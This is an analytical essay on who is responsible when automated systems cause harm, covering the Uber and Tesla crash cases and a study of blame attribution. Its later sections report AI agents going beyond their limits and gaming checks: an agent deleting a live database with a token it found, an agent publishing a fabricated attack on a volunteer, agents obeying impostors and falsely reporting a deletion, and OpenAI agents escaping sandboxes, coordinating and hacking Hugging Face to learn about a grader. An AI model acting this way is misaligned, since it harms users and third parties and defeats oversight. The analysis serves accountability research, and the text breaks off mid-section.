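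Much of this applies to the Tempe crash. Vasquez did not write the software, switch off Volvo's automatic braking or decide to work alone. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. People tend to stop checking a machine that rarely goes wrong. Safety researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB considered long glances away from the road a typical effect. Uber gave her a job that people do badly and did little to check how well she was doing it.

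But she had accepted the job of watching the road. Her training lasted three weeks and included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. Company rules banned phones, and Arizona law forbade drivers to watch a screen. She started streaming the show at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so complacency that set in during the drive cannot explain why she started it. She could also have taken control at any moment by touching the brake.

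The reply shows that Vasquez was to blame, but not that Uber was any less to blame, because a company that relies on a person to prevent deaths has its own duty to check that the person is doing so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule and fired nine of them. It could not have known that Vasquez would look down at that moment, but it had good reason to expect that some driver would. Elish's idea is most useful here for explaining how Vasquez, who really was at fault, came to take the blame for everyone else's faults as well. A video of someone looking away is also simpler evidence for a prosecutor than a series of staffing and engineering decisions.

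After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, left Volvo's braking on and dropped the one-second delay. Improvements made after an accident don't prove earlier carelessness, since the company may have learned something from the accident. But Uber probably didn't need the crash to learn the value of a second person, because it had employed one until a few months before.

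### Benavides v. Tesla

Thirteen months later, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

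Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first such case to reach trial, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, so Tesla could not blame the victims.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for; it checked for hands on the wheel when a camera could have checked whether the driver was watching the road; and the automatic brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

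In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. These points answer the claim about braking well, but they are less convincing against the other two claims, because a system that would not run on that road, or that detected a driver looking away, might have changed McGee's behaviour before he reached for the phone. Tesla called that speculation. The jury had to decide what McGee would have done in a different car, although nobody can test this.

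In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It valued the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and the harm to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla owes its percentage of each sum:

- Parents: 0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million
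- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.10 million
- Compensation from Tesla: $42.57 million
- Punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer and deter others: $200 million
- Total: $242.57 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not order him to pay anything. His 67% share of the fault reduced the amount Tesla owed by $86.43 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

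The percentage of fault the jury assigned to Tesla may also limit the punitive damages. Florida caps most punitive damages at three times the compensation. If compensation means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award is well within it. Tesla says it means only the company's own share, which would lower the limit to $127.71 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, objects that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more. It warns that companies will respond by withholding new features. It also argues that brakes that react to objects outside the lane would sometimes stop the car unnecessarily and cause other crashes. Uber did face this trade-off when it chose its one-second delay. But the trade-off matters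 much less for limits on where Autopilot can run. Uber's test software, for example, would start only on routes the company had mapped.

### How people judge the AI, the user and the developer

Jurors bring ordinary ideas about causation into court, so how people apply those ideas to AI matters. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American adults. Each participant read a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts or, in one experiment, a human did so after an AI told them to make money. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

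In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking. They rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. For blame, the scores were 78 and 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Effect size | AI's blame | User's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
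| User ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 |
| User set the goal, AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 |

The effect size measures the gap between the two causation ratings relative to how much that gap varied from person to person. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Once the AI had chosen the method, letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

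The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack banks, participants rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. Blame therefore depended on more than who was closest to the harm. Participants judged humans more harshly for the same choice, perhaps because they thought a human was freer to refuse.

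A fourth group of 160 people read versions that included the company behind the AI. In the first, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the second, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both, although it was the most distant from the theft. In the first version, the developer's causation rating was about 78, not significantly below the user's. Adding the developer lowered the user's causation ratings, significantly in the second version and less so in the first, but hardly changed the AI's.

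If Kiener is right that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, these participants were partly mistaken. Perhaps an innocent request looked more innocent to them beside a company that had skipped its safety tests. The result of the last experiment is harder to defend that way. Carro and Lagnado told another 160 people that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a tool, which carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's causation rating fell from 51 to 25, though the user had done nothing different. A defence lawyer could presumably lower a user's rating in a similar way by describing the software in more detail.

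All five experiments used variations on a single story about bank hacking. Unlike jurors, who hear both sides and deliberate, participants had no evidence to weigh and no one else to persuade. The pattern also differs from the outcome in Tempe, where the law punished the nearest human but not the developer. This may be because Vasquez's job was to watch, whereas the user in the story had only asked for money.

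### What a jury's percentage measures

If the crash in *Benavides* needed both McGee's inattention and a defect in the car, the two were equally necessary, because removing either one would have prevented it. The jury's decision to assign McGee two-thirds of the fault therefore doesn't mean that he caused two-thirds of the crash. Researchers have proposed formal measures of contribution for such cases, but nobody gave the jury one.

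The figures make more sense as a comparison of fault, meaning how far each party fell below the standard it should have met. But the comparison is awkward, because McGee's lapse lasted a few seconds and endangered the people near one intersection, while Tesla's decisions took years and affected every car with the same design. A jury looking at a single crash may find the driver's conduct much worse, although the company's conduct put more people at risk. The result also depends on whom the jury is comparing. McGee and Tesla shared 100% of the fault between them, while a jury in Tempe might have had to divide it among Uber, Vasquez, Arizona and Herzberg herself.

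The jury does not seem to have divided fault by ability to pay. Each percentage point moved from McGee to Tesla would have given the plaintiffs another $1.29 million, yet the jury left two-thirds of the fault with McGee, the driver, who was not in court. Wealth may have influenced the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the award. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors the company was worth about $77 billion and called $236 million a rounding error. The jury also set total compensation at $129 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $109 million, which also increased what Tesla had to pay without changing its percentage.

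The same percentages can lead to very different payments. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, because their rules bar claims by people who were mostly to blame. Tesla's conduct would have been identical. The percentage indicates relative fault, but the payment also depends on a legal rule that reflects further choices about whom to protect.

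### When no one is watching

Tesla's defence depended on McGee's duty to watch the road. A company that sells an agent to work overnight cannot use that defence, because customers buy the agent so that they can stop watching. Tesla may soon face the same problem, since it hopes to run taxis with no driver. The clinic manager whose agent moves appointments while she is at home is more like a passenger in one of those taxis than like McGee, and it would be wrong to give her 67% of the fault for failing to intervene.

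She still has duties, but they fall before and after the run. She chooses the task and what the agent can access, and she ought to check the diary in the morning, before patients miss their treatment. The tool-maker has more duties, because it must provide the protection an attentive driver would have given. The defects alleged in Autopilot have close counterparts in agents. A tool-maker can restrict an agent to the systems for which it was tested, as a car-maker can restrict a driving system to suitable roads. It can also make the agent stop before an irreversible action, and check whether customers read the warnings.

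Approval requests could easily create a new moral crumple zone. Suppose the clinic's tool requires the manager to approve 200 diary changes one at a time, and the 163rd cancels the appointment of the patient with the infected wound. If she clicks "approve" without noticing, the record will show that a human authorised the cancellation. But she may have had less real control than Vasquez, who had a clear view of the road and one obvious thing to do. Whether she is to blame for approving it should depend on whether the request made the stakes clear and gave her a realistic chance to notice them. A tool-maker whose records show customers approving hundreds of changes within seconds knows that those customers are not reading the requests, much as Uber knew that some of its drivers were looking at their phones.

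## Agents run by private users: a deleted database and an attack on a volunteer's reputation

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Two months earlier, another agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. PocketOS had chosen to use its agent and knew every company involved, but the programmer had no say in the use of the other agent, and the person running it has stayed anonymous.

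### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account that weekend, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a credential did not match.
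2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database sits.
3. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway one delete command with this token, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
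5. The volume turned out to hold the live data, along with the backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy of the data PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

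Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive restored it from disaster backups on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained, but Railway says the customer has everything back, and Crane mentions no gap in the 27 April post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. The lasting damage was probably much smaller than it first seemed, though the rental firms had already gone a weekend without their records.

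### What each party chose

PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it. Crane says the company did not know that a token made for web domains could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab largely concedes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that a narrower token was available, but that Railway had not made it obvious which to pick.

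Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how narrowly a token's access could be limited. Crane says that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a single workspace or project, and even to one environment within a project. Both may be partly right, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to a particular operation. Web domains usually belong to the live service, so even a well-chosen token for managing them might have been able to delete the live database.

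Cursor's contribution is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. The agent also had a written rule, but as the agent later quoted it, the rule covered "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the quoted wording did not cover deleting a disk. A competent programmer would have understood the point of the rule anyway, but a model may not, which is why Crane argues that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard.

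Cursor can also make the agent stop and ask for approval. According to a reply on its user forum, in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, its protection against deleting files does not cover terminal commands, which coding agents use for much of their work. For those, the user has to choose a setting that requires approval or allows only listed commands. Crane does not mention which setting PocketOS used. If the company had turned approval off, it gave up a check it could have kept, but if approval was on and the command ran anyway, Cursor's product failed. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, Cursor's staff asked which setting was in use when another customer lost data, and said their engineers were "aware of this class of issue".

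Anthropic trained the model that made the decision. When Crane asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation of almost anything on request. The commands are better evidence, because they show that the agent met an obstacle, looked for a credential nobody had given it for the job, and used it to do something it could not undo. An employee would be in trouble for doing that even if the disk had been the right one.

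Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its report. Crane left the question of the model-maker's responsibility for a later post. Whether Anthropic deserves blame depends largely on how often it had seen this behaviour in testing and what it had told customers about it.

Railway decided how much damage one command could do. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Crane also quotes Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway almost certainly knew about the danger. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that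 the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

Railway also wants agents on its platform. It offers to connect Claude Code, Cursor and several others with a single command, and Crane says it promoted its agent connection the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab observes that agents interpret tasks more loosely than people do and are often wrong about what is live and what is a test. A host that invites agents knowing this has a strong reason to make deletion reversible.

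### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Legal economists often ask which party could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. In this case it was probably Railway. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and within days of the incident it extended the delay to its programming interface. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive ten minutes after the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would have saved the database. The change also protects every other customer, including those who have never considered the risks of tokens.

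A confirmation prompt would have been less reliable, because an agent that can send a delete command can also type "DELETE" into a box. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, which would work if the person read it.

PocketOS could also have taken a cheap precaution by keeping a recent copy of its data with another company. Crane has a point that copies on the same disk hardly count as backups, but a firm that holds other businesses' bookings ought to find out where its backups are. A separate copy would have protected it against fires, hackers and a bankrupt host as well as careless agents. Both companies' precautions were cheap, so neither can excuse itself by pointing to what the other failed to do.

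Railway also seems more to blame than PocketOS, because it knew more about the danger. It had written the deletion rule and had just seen what the rule could do to a customer, whereas PocketOS had misunderstood a token that Railway admits was confusing.

### What PocketOS owed its customers

Crane attributes the incident to failures by Cursor, by Railway and in the backup architecture. That may be a fair complaint from a business to its suppliers, but it does not relieve PocketOS of responsibility to the rental firms, which had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway. Some of them had been paying PocketOS for five years. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS and Crane as the deployers and Anthropic as the developer, which is roughly how a customer would see it.

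Like the clinic whose agent cancelled an appointment, PocketOS had to answer for the harm whether or not it was the party most at fault. It owed its customers a prompt explanation and help getting through the weekend, and Crane seems to have worked hard to help them. It also had to correct its billing, because the payment system was still charging some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected this to take weeks. A refund for the lost days would have been reasonable too. PocketOS could then try to recover the cost from Railway or Cursor, and Crane says he has contacted lawyers, but it would be unfair to make the rental firms wait until that dispute is settled.

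### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the agent had picked a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In the post, it accused him of "gatekeeping" and, as 404 Media quotes it, of having "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

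Shambaugh describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The attack was 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. Activity records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. The account later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

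The user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously about a week later. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to messages, files and scheduled tasks. The user had told the agent to find and fix faults in other people's projects and to blog often about its work. When it reported maintainers' comments, the user usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The user denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When they heard that people were angry, they told the agent to "act more professional", and they left it running for six days after the attack.

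The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to swear when it suited and "Don't stand down". The agent was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh finds the file remarkably tame. It contains no tricks for getting round a model's safety training and no instruction to harm anyone. That makes the user's intentions look less sinister, but it should worry model makers, since many people might write something similar for fun.

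The user may not have written all of the agent's instructions. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to revise them, and the user did not know when some of the most combative lines appeared. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the user ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

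The user is to blame on all three accounts, though for different things. Someone who ordered the attack or wrote it is responsible for it in the ordinary way. If the agent acted alone, the user was careless in letting it publish about strangers without reading what it wrote. They could have expected an agent with those instructions to insult somebody sooner or later, though it would be harsh to say they should have foreseen this particular attack, which Shambaugh himself calls the first of its kind. Once they knew about the attack, leaving it online was a choice, and the user is to blame for those six days whichever account is true.

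Calling the project an experiment makes this worse, because the maintainers were its subjects and nobody had asked them to take part. A university researcher would normally need approval and consent for a study like that, and would have to stop it once a participant came to harm.

The agent posted an argument that an operator is unlike a boss, because an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. This is wrong, because the user could have required approval before anything went online, rewritten the personality file, or switched the agent off. Shambaugh asked the user to shut it down, and the account then stopped posting. In any case, some recent laws would stop defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

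### When nobody can find the user

Shambaugh was wronged again that week, though less seriously, when a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI to write about the attack and the article quoted him saying things he had never said. The site admitted the error and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as an example of accountability working. AI had produced false statements about him in both cases, but only the article came from a named person with an employer.

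The volunteer could do very little about the agent. For days he did not know whether a malicious person, a careless one or no one at all was behind it. He wrote a rebuttal within hours, and thinks it worked because he already understood how such agents behave and had kept his private details off the internet. Most people would be less well prepared. After the user came forward, all he had was an anonymous statement that nobody could check and what he called a half-hearted apology. He could not sue a pseudonym or claim compensation from it, and the user suffered no visible loss.

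A later case differed in that the founder of the targeted company knew whom to ask for an explanation and which company employed him. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports that agents scanned the network of Primcloud, a cloud company, and, according to its founder, tried to get at customers' secrets. The engineer who ran them worked for Railway, the host in the PocketOS case, and admitted it. No data was lost, but agents looking for customers' secrets could have done far more damage than a rude blog post.

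If the user can't be found, the model-makers are poor candidates to hold responsible instead. The Decoder reports that the user switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw's makers are answerable for a design that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, but they had no contact with this agent. GitHub, which hosted the account, was better placed than either to act, since it could suspend the account and preserve the records. But it did not cause the attack, and holding it responsible for everything its members publish would be excessive.

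Shambaugh wants rules requiring AI agents to be identified and their owners to be traceable and liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. He points out that the large laboratories' safety filters don't cover agents running open models on home computers. Platform rules could still apply to these agents, because they need accounts to post in public.

People have good reasons to be anonymous online, and many volunteers contribute to free software under a pseudonym. Platforms could mostly address this concern by keeping the name of an agent's owner private and releasing it only by court order. Owners would sometimes lie about who they are. But a user who chooses to run an agent where nobody can trace it removes the victim's only means of getting an answer, which is a wrong in addition to whatever the agent does.

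### Agents that obey the wrong person

In both cases, the owner had set the agent to work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when people other than the owner give an agent instructions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run almost any command and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

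One researcher emailed a secret to an agent she did not own, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so under pressure it offered to reset its entire email set-up instead, checked that she wanted this, and went ahead. The owner had to reinstall the email software. The secret was still in the mailbox on the mail company's website, although the agent had reported it deleted.

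Unlike PocketOS's agent, this agent asked before doing something drastic, but it asked the stranger who wanted the deletion and never asked the owner, who would be harmed by it. A tool-maker that adds an approval step therefore also has to make sure the request reaches someone with the right to approve it.

Another researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative control. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to give an agent a made-up accusation against a named person and told it to spread it. The agent emailed everyone on its contact list. The message would have looked to its recipients much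 like the work of MJ Rathbun, but the owner had done nothing except leave the agent running.

Shapira and colleagues documented eleven such cases and several failed attempts. One agent refused more than fourteen versions of a request disguised as an administrator's command. The researchers did not try to measure how often agents fail, and they gave these agents unusually free access, so the results show what can happen but not how likely it is.

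Shapira and colleagues' main finding about responsibility is that people tend to treat the owner as responsible, while the agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to that owner". The agents tended to serve whoever was most insistent or had spoken most recently. According to the researchers, this happens because a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, with no dependable way to distinguish which of them carries authority.

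Shapira and colleagues ask whether the owner, the person who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for the results, and leave the question open. In the impersonation cases, the impostor seems fairly clearly to blame, just as someone who tricks a receptionist into handing over a key is to blame for the burglary. The owner still owes a correction to the person falsely accused, since the message came from the owner's agent and the owner can write to the same contacts. Whoever configured the agent could also have listed the owner's permanent account number in its instructions, a partial fix that Shapira and colleagues suggest.

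Responsibility for the email reset is harder to assign. The researcher approved a drastic step on a system that was not hers, but an ordinary person in her place might not have known how a reset would affect somebody else. The owner had enabled the agent to wipe its own email set-up but had given it no way to delete a single message. In that situation, most of the responsibility seems to lie with the people who set up the agent, who in this study were the researchers.

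### Does whoever grants access accept the risk?

A simple rule that would cover all these cases is that the person who gives an agent access accepts the risk of what it does. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* defends a version of this rule called the Downstream Principle. When one party offers a service and another accepts it, the receiver is responsible for accepting because they made the final choice and could have refused. Under this principle, users who agree to a product's terms and conditions take on the duty to use it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. It allows exceptions, since proof of negligence might shift the balance of blame.

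There is a good deal to be said for the rule. The user usually knows better than anyone else what is at stake, gets the benefit of the work, and can keep a password out of the agent's reach. If users expect to bear the losses, they will be more careful. But the cases differ in ways that the rule ignores:

| | PocketOS | matplotlib | The email reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Railway had documented that deletion was permanent, but had not made the token's powers clear | No known earlier attack of this kind, but a combative personality file | The researchers were looking for failures |
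| Access | A token left in an unrelated file | A GitHub account and a blog, with permission to publish unread | Nearly full control of an isolated machine |
| Benefit | PocketOS saved labour, and its suppliers earned fees | The user satisfied their curiosity | The researchers learned something |
| Repair | Railway restored the data and PocketOS helped its customers | The user could have removed the post but left it up | The owner reinstalled the software |

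Part of the trouble is that "accepting a risk" can mean two things, and someone can do either without doing the other. It can mean giving up a complaint, as a skier does against the resort when she accepts the risk of falling. It can also mean agreeing to answer to people who are harmed, as a shopkeeper who accepts the risk of hiring a driver does to anyone the driver hits.

Like a skier, PocketOS accepted some risks and not others. Anyone who uses a coding agent knows that it may write bad code, so PocketOS could hardly complain to Anthropic about that. But a skier does not accept the risk of a chairlift with a hidden fault. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and Railway admits that this was easy to get wrong. Terms and conditions do not help much, because people can agree to them without understanding the danger. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial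 Intelligence* concedes that people often accept them "with only half a thought".

PocketOS also arguably did not grant this access. Suppose you let a cleaner into your flat, and he searches the drawers, finds the key to your safe and empties it. You were careless with the key, but you did not give him permission to open the safe. An agent that finds and uses access it was not given has exceeded its permission in the same way, which raises the question of whether those who built it to work like that are responsible. Users will have less of an excuse as they learn that agents do this.

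The rule is much stronger in the shopkeeper's sense. PocketOS had to answer to the rental firms, and MJ Rathbun's user had to answer to Shambaugh, because each had let an agent act on matters that affected other people. Neither could accept a risk on somebody else's behalf. Shambaugh had agreed to no terms and stood to gain almost nothing from the experiment. The agent attacked him for refusing the offer, which the Downstream Principle says a receiver is free to do.

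His case also shows that an agent's access can be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The agent had a GitHub account and a blog, which anyone can get in a few minutes. With the same access, it would probably have harmed nobody if its user had read each post before it went out. The instruction to respond without asking made it dangerous, so a rule about responsibility has to cover the supervision a user gives up as well as the access they grant.

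The warnings have become much clearer since April. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described a developer who allegedly lost that many files to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Someone who now gives a coding agent unrestricted access to a live system, with no separate backup, can't claim to be surprised when it deletes something. The makers of these tools have even less excuse, because they can collect reports from all their customers, while a developer hears about only a few accidents in the news.

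## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face: harm that no one ordered

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the software that ran them and set their task, so it was model-maker, tool-maker and user at once. This left less room to argue about which company was most at fault than there was after PocketOS lost its database, when several companies were involved. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for the break-in, and the agents' instructions were to do something else.

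### The test and its instructions

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that measures how well a model can hack. In each task, the agent must break into a practice program through a specific weakness and bring back a secret string called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it runs such tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it will need before release.

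Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after six days at OpenAI by two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found the instructions clear that an agent should use only the intended weakness and would fail the task if it got in another way.

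Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agent had no direct internet access, but it could download software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network.

### From a message board to Hugging Face's servers

On 8 July, agents stuck on tasks that were probably impossible began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in the package service, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days. They also used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet.

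Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which should have been enough to cheat. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about this grader, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its own version of the grader never made this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing, even in their test score.

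On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data, and then to run the agents' own commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

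According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They copied private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account, and put some of what they took into public datasets. They also took over a program that a customer of another company, Modal, was running in the cloud, and stored their tools in a stranger's account on a storage service.

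Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the loss as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reports no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models its users download. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace its credentials, bring in forensic specialists and check whether customers' data had been affected, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. At that point it knew that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but it did not know who was running them.

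OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert revealed that agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

Not every agent took part. OpenAI quotes one that read the message board and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." A second stopped because attacking an outside company was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it should have expected some to join even if joining had been rare. It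 was like the tool-maker with 10,000 clinics, except that it also ran every copy itself.

### The warnings OpenAI had

Agents had been escaping their limits for about two months. The table follows OpenAI's own account:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
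| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the package service and scanned the internal network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Security staff found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the route they knew about |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
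| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI's alerts led to an investigation only on 19 July |

The decision of 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singles out, is the hardest to defend, because the agents' targets were practice programs and did not include OpenAI's own network. Still, the decision is understandable, since responders who find hacking during a hacking test may take it as a sign that the test is working.

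OpenAI has a better excuse for the restart on 7 July. It had rebuilt the service, removed the exposed credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that neither company knew about. Still, OpenAI's staff had just seen agents discover a new flaw and take over the service that was supposed to contain them, so they could reasonably have expected that agents might find another.

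OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers, and some had already got out, so a break-in at another company was about the most obvious thing that could go wrong. Nobody could have predicted, though, that the agents would choose Hugging Face or that they would go there to learn about a grader.

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The lack of precedent would normally help its defence, but such behaviour, unheard-of in May, was already known by July, at least inside OpenAI.

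### What OpenAI chose

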